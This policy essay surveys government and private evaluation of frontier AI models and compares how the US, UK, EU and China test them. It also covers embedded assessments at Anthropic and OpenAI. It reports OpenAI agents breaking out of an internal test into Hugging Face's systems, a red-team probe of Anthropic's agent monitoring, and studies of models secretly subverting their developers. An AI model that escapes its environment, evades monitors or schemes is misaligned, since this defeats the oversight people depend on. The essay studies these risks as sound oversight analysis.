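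In July, NIST also announced a programme that grades models' performance in selected areas on data that developers don't have (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

### The United Kingdom

The AI Security Institute is part of the British government's technology department. Ministers set it up in November 2023 to study the risks of advanced AI. It isn't a regulator. It has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

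Bloomberg calls the institute the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models, in a story that NDTV Profit carried as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The Associated Press puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the institute's budget, which implies that the institute has roughly $80 million a year.

This funding pays for a much broader range of tests than the American order covers, from chemical weapons to manipulation. The institute publishes its testing software, which outside groups now use, but tries to keep sensitive questions private, much as Truong and colleagues recommend.

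When the institute finds a problem, it can tell the developer, brief ministers or publish a report. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, it has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in tests before release. Developers have a reason to want this help, because they would rather hear about a flaw from a government tester than discover it after an attack. But to judge how much the testing affected releases, we would need to know how many of those flaws the developers fixed before launch.

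The institute also shows how an evaluation body can build expertise and a reputation before it has any legal authority. This order makes sense if the tests are immature, because a body with a veto and unreliable tests could do a lot of damage. The approach's weakness became obvious in September 2026.

### Who gets to test first?

In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not received Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had told the institute that no organisation outside the US had access to the model. De Zoete added that the institute had tested Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

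Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model", because the developers are American companies. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

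The official's account is consistent with the British test of Astra if American testers had Astra first. OpenAI submitted Astra to the US government, but nobody has published when each government received it.

The White House wanted time to secure American systems before it shared such a model, even with an ally. This security reason is plausible, because a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software can also be used to attack it, and the institute asks for versions with the safeguards removed. But if American testers use all 30 days and the developer won't wait any longer, British testers get the model no earlier than the first trusted partners do.

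The two governments avoided this problem in late 2024, when their institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published joint reports. Joint testing takes less time than two separate rounds, but each institute has to trust the other with the model and some of its own tests.

The US government dropped its request in October, according to a Telegraph report that Reuters summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic didn't immediately comment. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name the others, so it isn't clear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. Asked how long the access would last, he said a country relying on someone else's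 technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

A British law requiring access would have solved only part of this problem. The UK has no major frontier developer, so its main leverage would be to make access a condition of selling in Britain. A developer might then have to choose between breaking British law and defying its own government, and the US government has more ways to hurt an American company. Bloomberg reported that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. An evaluation body outside the US therefore needs some agreement with the US government, whatever powers its own parliament gives it.

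### The European Union

The EU has the clearest legal powers of the four. Its AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026.

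Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of member states. It can do so when the documents a developer has supplied aren't enough to establish whether the developer is complying with the law, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to run the evaluation. Those experts must have relevant technical skills and be independent of every AI provider.

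The consortium led by FAR.AI is already building some of the weapons-related tests of AI models that the Commission would need, but the public doesn't know how much of that material will stay secret.

Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about it. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses access or ignores such a requirement faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

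This comes closer to power over release than anything in the US or the UK, but it probably comes too late to stop a launch. The Act generally doesn't apply to research and development before a developer places a model on the market. Developers of large models must notify the Commission earlier, within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold or learning that they will meet it, but it is doubtful at best that the Commission could then use Article 92 to demand an unreleased model. It would normally have to wait for the launch, and a recall can't retrieve a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are already on the internet.

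Before release, the EU relies mainly on tests that developers arrange. The Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025 as a way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories to appoint qualified independent external evaluators in addition to doing their own testing. A developer can skip the external evaluation if its model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without them if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint any. In that case, it must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

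The second exception may matter a lot, given how few organisations can do this work. The rule also has limited reach because the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, but Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission in some other way. Signatories choose their own evaluators and decide what to do with the findings, and the evaluators don't have to use secret tests.

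The Act also illustrates a difficulty in enforcing the results of secret tests. Before the Commission fines a developer, it has to share its preliminary findings and let the developer respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine. A developer facing a fine based on hidden questions would presumably ask to see them. The Commission's powers are too new for anyone to know whether it or the court would agree.

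### China

China requires companies to complete a security assessment and register with the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes general-purpose chatbots. The requirement comes from interim measures that the regulator and six other government bodies issued in 2023. The measures don't apply to companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover internal deployment. By the end of March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services.

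Most of the testing follows a public standard. A national standards committee issued it as a technical document in February 2024, and it became a national standard in 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

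The 2024 document requires the developer to write three banks of questions and recommends updating them at least monthly:

- The main bank has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Testers draw at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- A second bank has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. Testers draw at least 300, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them, so it can answer no more than 15 out of 300.
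- A third bank has at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about politics, history and religion. Testers again draw at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

The third bank is valuable because without it, a developer could pass by making its chatbot refuse anything remotely sensitive. A Western evaluation body that tested only for dangerous answers would create the same incentive to refuse too much, and would benefit from adding a similar check.

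These question banks are nearly the opposite of a private test suite, because the developer writes the questions and could easily train its model on them. The developer also runs the questions on its own service, or pays someone else to, and gives the questions and results to the regulator.

The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China were testing models from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot with large batches of questions, many of them about politically sensitive subjects and Xi Jinping. The officials also reviewed training data. An employee of one company, speaking anonymously, said that its model failed the first time for reasons that weren't very clear. The company asked its peers, guessed at what to change and passed on the second attempt. The process took months.

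That account is believable and fits the regulator's published powers, but it comes from a few unnamed people and is more than two years old. The regulator hasn't published its questions, how many it asks or what score a model needs to pass. It's also unclear whether every provincial office asks the same questions.

China's system shows that a regulator can use undisclosed questions to control launches at large companies, and that companies will put up with failures and delays if they have no other legal way to reach the public. It also shows that secrecy can lead companies to avoid whole subjects, because a company that fails without learning why can't tell which answers caused the failure.

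China's system is weak evidence about tests of dangerous abilities. Chinese officials check what a chatbot says, and a developer can often pass by filtering the output. Testing what a model can do without its filters takes far longer and requires much more access. The Cyberspace Administration is also a poor example of an independent body, since it answers to the Communist Party and enforces the party's political line.

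### The four systems compared

No government yet combines secret tests of dangerous abilities with a legal right of access to unreleased models and the power to stop their release. Britain and the US have secret tests of this kind. China has the right of access and the power to stop a release, but for a different kind of test. The EU can act against a dangerous model mainly after its release.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
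|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Voluntary agreements with CAISI; Executive Order 14409 for cyber tests | Voluntary agreements; no statutory powers | AI Act, enforceable with fines since 2 August 2026 | Interim measures of 2023 |
| **Tests** | Private benchmarks at CAISI; classified cyber benchmarks under the order | The institute's own tests of weapons, cyber, autonomy, manipulation and safeguards | Weapons-related tests in preparation; developers also hire outside evaluators under the Code | Developers' own question banks, plus the regulator's undisclosed questions |
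| **Access to the model** | Developers volunteer it, often with safeguards reduced | Developers volunteer it, but US officials have interfered | The Commission can demand it, probably only after release | Developers must submit to assessment before offering a public service |
| **After a bad result** | Officials can inform the developer and other agencies | The institute can inform the developer and ministers, or publish | The Commission can require fixes, restriction or withdrawal, and impose fines | The regulator can withhold registration |
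| **What it shows about power over release** | Rival developers will share unreleased models with one tester | A public body can build expertise without legal powers | A legislature can let a regulator take a model off the market | Undisclosed questions can hold up a launch |
| **What it leaves open** | Whether developers would cooperate with a tester that could block them | Whether access would survive another dispute with Washington | Whether a penalty based on secret tests would survive in court | Whether such a gate would work for dangerous abilities |

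## What have private evaluators been allowed to see and publish?

Private evaluators have no legal powers, so they see only what a developer agrees to show them. Until 2026, developers usually let them test a nearly finished model over an API for a few days or weeks. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI also let a few evaluators work inside the companies, on terms that limit what the public can learn from the visits.

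### From testing models to examining companies

OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints of its models since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Outside groups tested GPT-5 for skills such as cyberattack, deception and planning laboratory work. Evaluators often had little time. METR said it had less time with OpenAI's o3 than with the earlier o1, and that more elicitation could have raised the scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR also said that testing a model's capabilities before release isn't enough to manage the risks.

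More time wouldn't fully answer that last complaint, because an outsider with only API access can't see what permissions a model has during internal deployment or who watches it. METR therefore began to examine the developers too. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also told METR in confidence how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and each developer then decided which of its confidential information could appear in the public version. METR designed the exercise to be repeated at intervals, whether or not anyone is about to release a model.

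METR has also reviewed Anthropic's safety arguments. In March, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after reading an unredacted copy. Anthropic had revised the report in the meantime, so METR reviewed both versions and explained how its two reviews differed.

A second review, in May, was unfavourable. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. An evaluator that can publish such a verdict has some independence, although readers can't check the confidential material behind it.

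### The first visits

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks trying to find weaknesses by attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. The tester found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one that METR described as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is good evidence that working inside a company can reveal things that testing through an API doesn't, although it comes from one person's test of part of one system.

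The next visit followed an accident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, went to OpenAI to investigate how the agents had behaved. They initially had two days on site, and two further invitations brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). That is at most 18 working days between the three of them.

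They couldn't query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They worked from data sets that OpenAI supplied, asked how OpenAI had compiled them, and requested a more complete set of transcripts. There was far too much to read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An evaluator needs enough people, or much better tools, to make use of this kind of access.

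METR and Redwood also ran a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, apparently separate from the investigation. Each sent one researcher to examine the company's monitoring of its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the building.

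OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions, so readers couldn't tell whether something important was missing. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. A contract for a visit like this should probably include a return visit to check any fixes.

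### Two pledges and a dispute

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve models more slowly. His first step was to bring in embedded evaluators, which he said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to do. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

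Later that month Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement under which each company will hire an external auditor. OpenAI describes its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That is a weaker promise than Altman's, because an auditor could assess a company's controls from documents the company selects, without anything like an employee's access.

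The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. On 22 September OpenAI set out four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time to fix a problem before anyone publishes it. That is reasonable for a security flaw, because attackers could exploit it, but it needs a deadline so that companies can't use it to delay bad news.

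In mid-October Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A later Reuters story, carried by CNA as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, cited an unnamed source who said that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. Another source said the disagreement is hard to settle because the information a company considers its most valuable property may also be what an evaluator needs to judge the risk. Details of a training method, for example, might explain both why a model is so capable and why it deceives people.

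The companies also worried that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. *Embedded Assessments* suggests a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor, similar to the one-year ban on some senior American bank examiners taking paid work from banks they have supervised. With strict enough rules, an evaluator could pose less risk than an employee, who may be able to move directly to a rival. The paper also argues that working on site can be safer for the developer than remote testing, because remote testers often need login details that an attacker could steal. These points answer the worry about leaks fairly well, but they don't address what an evaluator publishes openly, which was the subject of the dispute.

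On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and that evaluators disclose any redactions and limits on their access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. The six can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it will generally try to share details when there is a strong enough reason. The six can't share their work even with METR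 colleagues who are helping Anthropic on other projects.

METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two agreed on in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the withheld text.

Anthropic has much tighter terms for its other evaluators. It is developing three tiers of access:

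- In the first tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public.
- In the third, which only METR is known to have reached, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights.

SecureBio, which is in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is due to work on model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic was also in talks with Hugging Face.

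A body that needed approval to publish couldn't credibly report that a model was safe, because readers couldn't know whether an unfavourable report had been withheld. The first tier may be a sensible trial period for evaluators, but its results deserve less trust.

In November, METR reported on the speed of AI development at Anthropic, in a project that began before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that METR interviewed staff and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR kept control of its conclusions, but Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates.

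Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that "we redacted a lot" and that this makes the work harder to check. He said that explaining the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and increase the risk by helping others go faster (full statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Both reasons are plausible, but commercial sensitivity would apply to almost anything interesting that an evaluator could find at a frontier developer, so a contract should limit its use as a reason for redaction. The public got METR's conclusion without much of the evidence, much like anyone who reads a score from a private test suite.

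### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary a lot.

Apollo Research will send six people to OpenAI for four months to look for subversion, meaning a model secretly working against its developer. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the four claims they will assess: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that it would show in their reasoning. Apollo will receive code, training data, records of training runs and access to intermediate checkpoints. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property.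 It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

Apollo can talk only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. Its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any other employee who approaches them. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI against gossip and honest misunderstandings. The approved list is harder to defend because it makes it difficult for employees to report a problem quietly.

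Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce isn't taking payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. It can ask for more access during the pilot and will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Disputes go first to Transluce's contact person at OpenAI and can then go to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If that doesn't resolve them, Transluce can raise its concerns directly with the committee, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

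But Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. If an evaluation body accepted this clause, the public might learn nothing about a model before its launch, or ever if the developer never released it. The clause does less damage if the people who decide on release see everything, as the committee will here.

METR plans two assessments. The first covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR will use checkpoints from the run, transcripts and monitoring records to look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within agreed limits. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than METR asked for in its October proposal. The second assessment would cover OpenAI's monitoring and has only preliminary agreement.

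Goodfire, a company that builds tools for studying the inside of AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor training runs and fix unwanted behaviour. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for people at OpenAI. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right.

Four of the arrangements compare as follows:

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (monitoring pilot) | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
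|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Team** | One researcher from each | Six people | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| **Duration** | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Meant to be ongoing, from October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| **Systems opened** | Internal code and documents | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, without customer data, privileged material or architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, code, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
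| **Contact with employees** | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved staff only | Approved researchers only |
| **Redaction** | OpenAI can redact sensitive information from the summary | Narrow categories agreed in advance | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, including evidence | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
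| **Right to describe limits** | Evaluators can't independently disclose redactions | METR can dispute redactions publicly | Apollo can explain the effect of redactions and report refusals to confirm information | Transluce can report refused requests and the effect of redactions |

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said these conversations matter because they show outsiders what they are missing. She also objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

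Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argued that an investigation isn't independent if the company under investigation decides much of what the investigators see and gives each of them different terms. Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible assessors, but thought the programme clearly fell short of Altman's pledge. He also noticed that OpenAI announced the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning the pledge.

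OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

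She may well be right, since few outsiders have ever seen a frontier developer's training records. But Altman promised employee-like access, and one of OpenAI's own assessors says the access given falls short of that. The lack of an agreed standard is also a weak excuse, because METR had published a detailed proposal in October and Anthropic had announced much broader access a month before OpenAI's programme began.

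### What should a contract include?

*Embedded Assessments*, whose lead author worked at the research organisation GovAI, is an attempt to supply such a standard. It sets out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle beforehand, and recommends minimum terms:

1. **What can the evaluators examine?** At least three things: how the developer monitors its internal agents, what restrictions it puts on them, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training and use.
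2. **How do they gather information?** They get the same access to systems, documents and people as employees who do similar work. If the developer refuses a request, it has to give a specific reason.
3. **How long do they stay?** Continuously. Where that isn't yet feasible, they make periodic visits that can run longer if needed.
4. **When do they investigate?** A serious incident or a major change triggers an extra investigation. The paper also lists unannounced visits as an option.
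5. **What terms protect each side?** The contract covers access, security, the evaluators' independence and legal protection before work starts.
6. **What do they publish?** They publish a detailed report at least every three months. The developer can redact sensitive information, but the evaluators keep editorial control and state whether a redaction affects their conclusions.
7. **Who has to act on a problem?** A named senior employee is accountable for the response, and serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body. The developer publishes its plan for the recommendations it accepts.

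METR's contract with Anthropic comes closest to these terms. Transluce's pilot does well on escalation, because a board committee gets the full findings, but its six weeks fall far short of continuous access. The paper also proposes that, as the assessments mature, the most serious concerns go to a government body if the company fails to deal with them.

The paper mentions the option of an exit clause, which could let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the evaluator publishes its findings. This could undermine the other options, because a developer that expected bad results would have a strong reason to withdraw. The evaluator would at least need the right to announce the withdrawal.

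The paper also takes seriously the worry that by inviting evaluators in, a developer may create evidence that someone later uses against it in court. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a report that its security consultant had written. A developer that refuses evaluators avoids this, so as long as assessments are voluntary, the more careful companies carry the extra risk. That is a decent argument for requiring every frontier developer to accept assessments.

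### Who brings their own tests?

Most embedded assessors mainly inspect the developer's code, training records and test results, and run experiments to follow up what they find. This work could reveal that a developer ignored a warning or tested the wrong version of a model, which a private test suite can't do. But it doesn't supply hidden questions to run on every developer's models, so it can't easily show how one company's model compares with another's.

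SecureBio, which has its own biological tests, comes closest to the evaluation body in this respect, but its current work for Anthropic is a review of a chapter that Anthropic wrote. Apollo Research also brings its own methods. Its *Scheming research* reports that Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (pursuing a hidden goal), and compared it with other OpenAI models. It isn't clear how much of that test material is secret. At OpenAI, Apollo will combine its own testing with a study of the company's records.

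METR has its own test tasks too, but inside the two companies it mostly examines their systems and records. Redwood did the same at OpenAI. Transluce will mainly judge the quality of OpenAI's tests, though it can run some of its own. Goodfire brings software for looking inside models and has not announced a test suite. Faculty's planned work for Anthropic includes evaluations, but it isn't clear whether Faculty will write them.

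An evaluator could do both jobs, and a body that holds private tests would benefit from seeing how the developer elicited and measured the same abilities. But embedded assessors usually work on the developer's equipment. OpenAI is providing the devices and infrastructure for Transluce's pilot, so any secret test Transluce brought would have to run on machines that OpenAI controls.

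## What legal form could the body take?

An evaluation body could be a government office, an agency with its own statute, a licensed private evaluator, an industry association or an international organisation. The choice affects who can dismiss the body's head, whether it can compel a developer to hand over a model, and whether it can receive classified material. It also affects how fast the body can act and whether developers can choose a more lenient tester.

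### An office in a government department

The body could be an office inside a government department, like CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. Ministers can create such an office without a new law, so it can start work within months. It can also hold classified tests. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, note that some private staff can get security clearances. But they think large-scale work on classified tests is difficult in the private sector, and impossible for the most sensitive material. They also warn against exaggerating the need for clearances. Much of the work on biological tests, such as checking how well a model troubleshoots laboratory methods, doesn't need secret material.

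The drawback is that the government can redirect the office, replace its head or close it. A test result that would delay an important product goes to a minister who may also be trying to attract the developer's investment. CAISI has already had to renegotiate its agreements to suit a new administration. The office can only ask for access unless the legislature gives the department legal powers.

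### A statutory agency at arm's length

A legislature can instead create an agency by statute, give its head a fixed term and limit the grounds for dismissal. Nuclear regulators in Britain and the US work roughly like this. The statute can also require developers to hand over models before release and make it a crime to leak a test question.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how such an agency might gain control over releases. Developers would first share the results of their own safety tests. Independent testers would later run the tests, and eventually a regulator would use the results to decide whether to authorise a release. If it wasn't satisfied, it could require more tests, more safeguards or further training. Belfield would enforce this by preventing developers that refused oversight from accumulating enough computer chips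 to train a frontier model. That would give the regulator leverage long before release, a stage at which the European Commission has very little. As Belfield acknowledges, the plan depends on frontier training continuing to need huge amounts of computing power.

An American statute may not protect the agency's head for long. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of several independent agencies while they challenged their dismissals in court. Legislation can also take years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not fine developers of general-purpose models under it until August 2026.

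### Private evaluators with a state licence

The state could decide which private evaluators are competent and leave them to write and run the tests. Private evaluators can hire quickly and specialise. But each would probably hold its own private test suite, so their results would be hard to compare.

Developers could also look for the most lenient evaluator. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could try another. Secret tests would make the problem worse, because outsiders couldn't see that one evaluator's questions were easier.

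American legislators have mostly chosen this form. California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set out how it will designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an applicant's expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. Its procedure for suspending IVOs must also take cybersecurity lapses into account, so an IVO that let its test questions leak could be suspended.

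Applicants have to submit the benchmarks they propose to use, and the law doesn't specify whether that includes the test questions. IVOs may redact their later annual reports to protect trade secrets or public safety, but that permission doesn't cover the application. The agency should ask for descriptions of the tests and leave the questions with the evaluator.

SB 813 doesn't require developers to use an IVO before releasing a model. An early version went much further, according to the drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Private organisations would have certified models and withdrawn certificates from those that no longer met their requirements. If someone sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless there was evidence to the contrary. This would have given developers a good reason to get certified,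 but also to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but isn't conclusive.

A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If the same definition applies to the register, a body that only measures what models can do might not have to join. Registered auditors can't negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have banned them from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit.

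Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits under SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement starts a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Auditors will check whether developers follow their own stated safety protocols (as the law firm Akerman explained before the signing), so a developer with a weak protocol could pass.

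The Illinois auditors must be competent and financially independent, but the law doesn't name an authority to license them. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release a model about every two months, so a developer could release five or six models between audits. Illinois also requires developers to send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal deployment (Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026)). These summaries could warn officials about a model before its release, but the developer writes them.

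Kalkar and colleagues also summarise measures in Connecticut and Ohio. Connecticut's HB 5222, enacted in May 2026, sets up a voluntary pilot in which up to five approved IVOs will assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. Companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. An Ohio bill would let the state revoke an evaluator's licence if its methods became obsolete, which is a sensible rule for tests that become less useful over time.

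Two federal proposals were still pending in October 2026:

- The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months. The evaluators would need a licence through the Department of Commerce and would check that developers were reducing catastrophic risks.
- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, would have CAISI license the evaluators, who would also audit developers twice a year. It would override some state AI laws and protect evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That would stop a developer from suing over an unwelcome result, but it would also remove one penalty for careless testing.

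None of these measures appears to set up a confidential test suite or give an evaluator a say in release decisions. California's law expressly doesn't make an audit a condition of release, and Illinois's audits are annual. Kalkar and colleagues don't mention confidential tests or a say for evaluators in their summaries of the Connecticut law and the two federal proposals.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a stronger system of private auditing. Their auditors would examine a whole company, including its internal deployment, its security and how it makes safety decisions. The proposal defines four levels of assurance, which depend partly on how much the auditor has to take on trust:

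1. The first level matches the best current practice, and every frontier developer should start there.
2. At the second, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. The leading developers should aim for this soon.
3. The third would go deeper still, but isn't yet feasible.
4. The fourth would let auditors rule out any deception serious enough to matter. It isn't feasible yet either.

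One proposal would have a nonprofit supervise the auditors of AI developers, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The government would have final approval of the nonprofit's standards, and auditors could lose their accreditation. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor.

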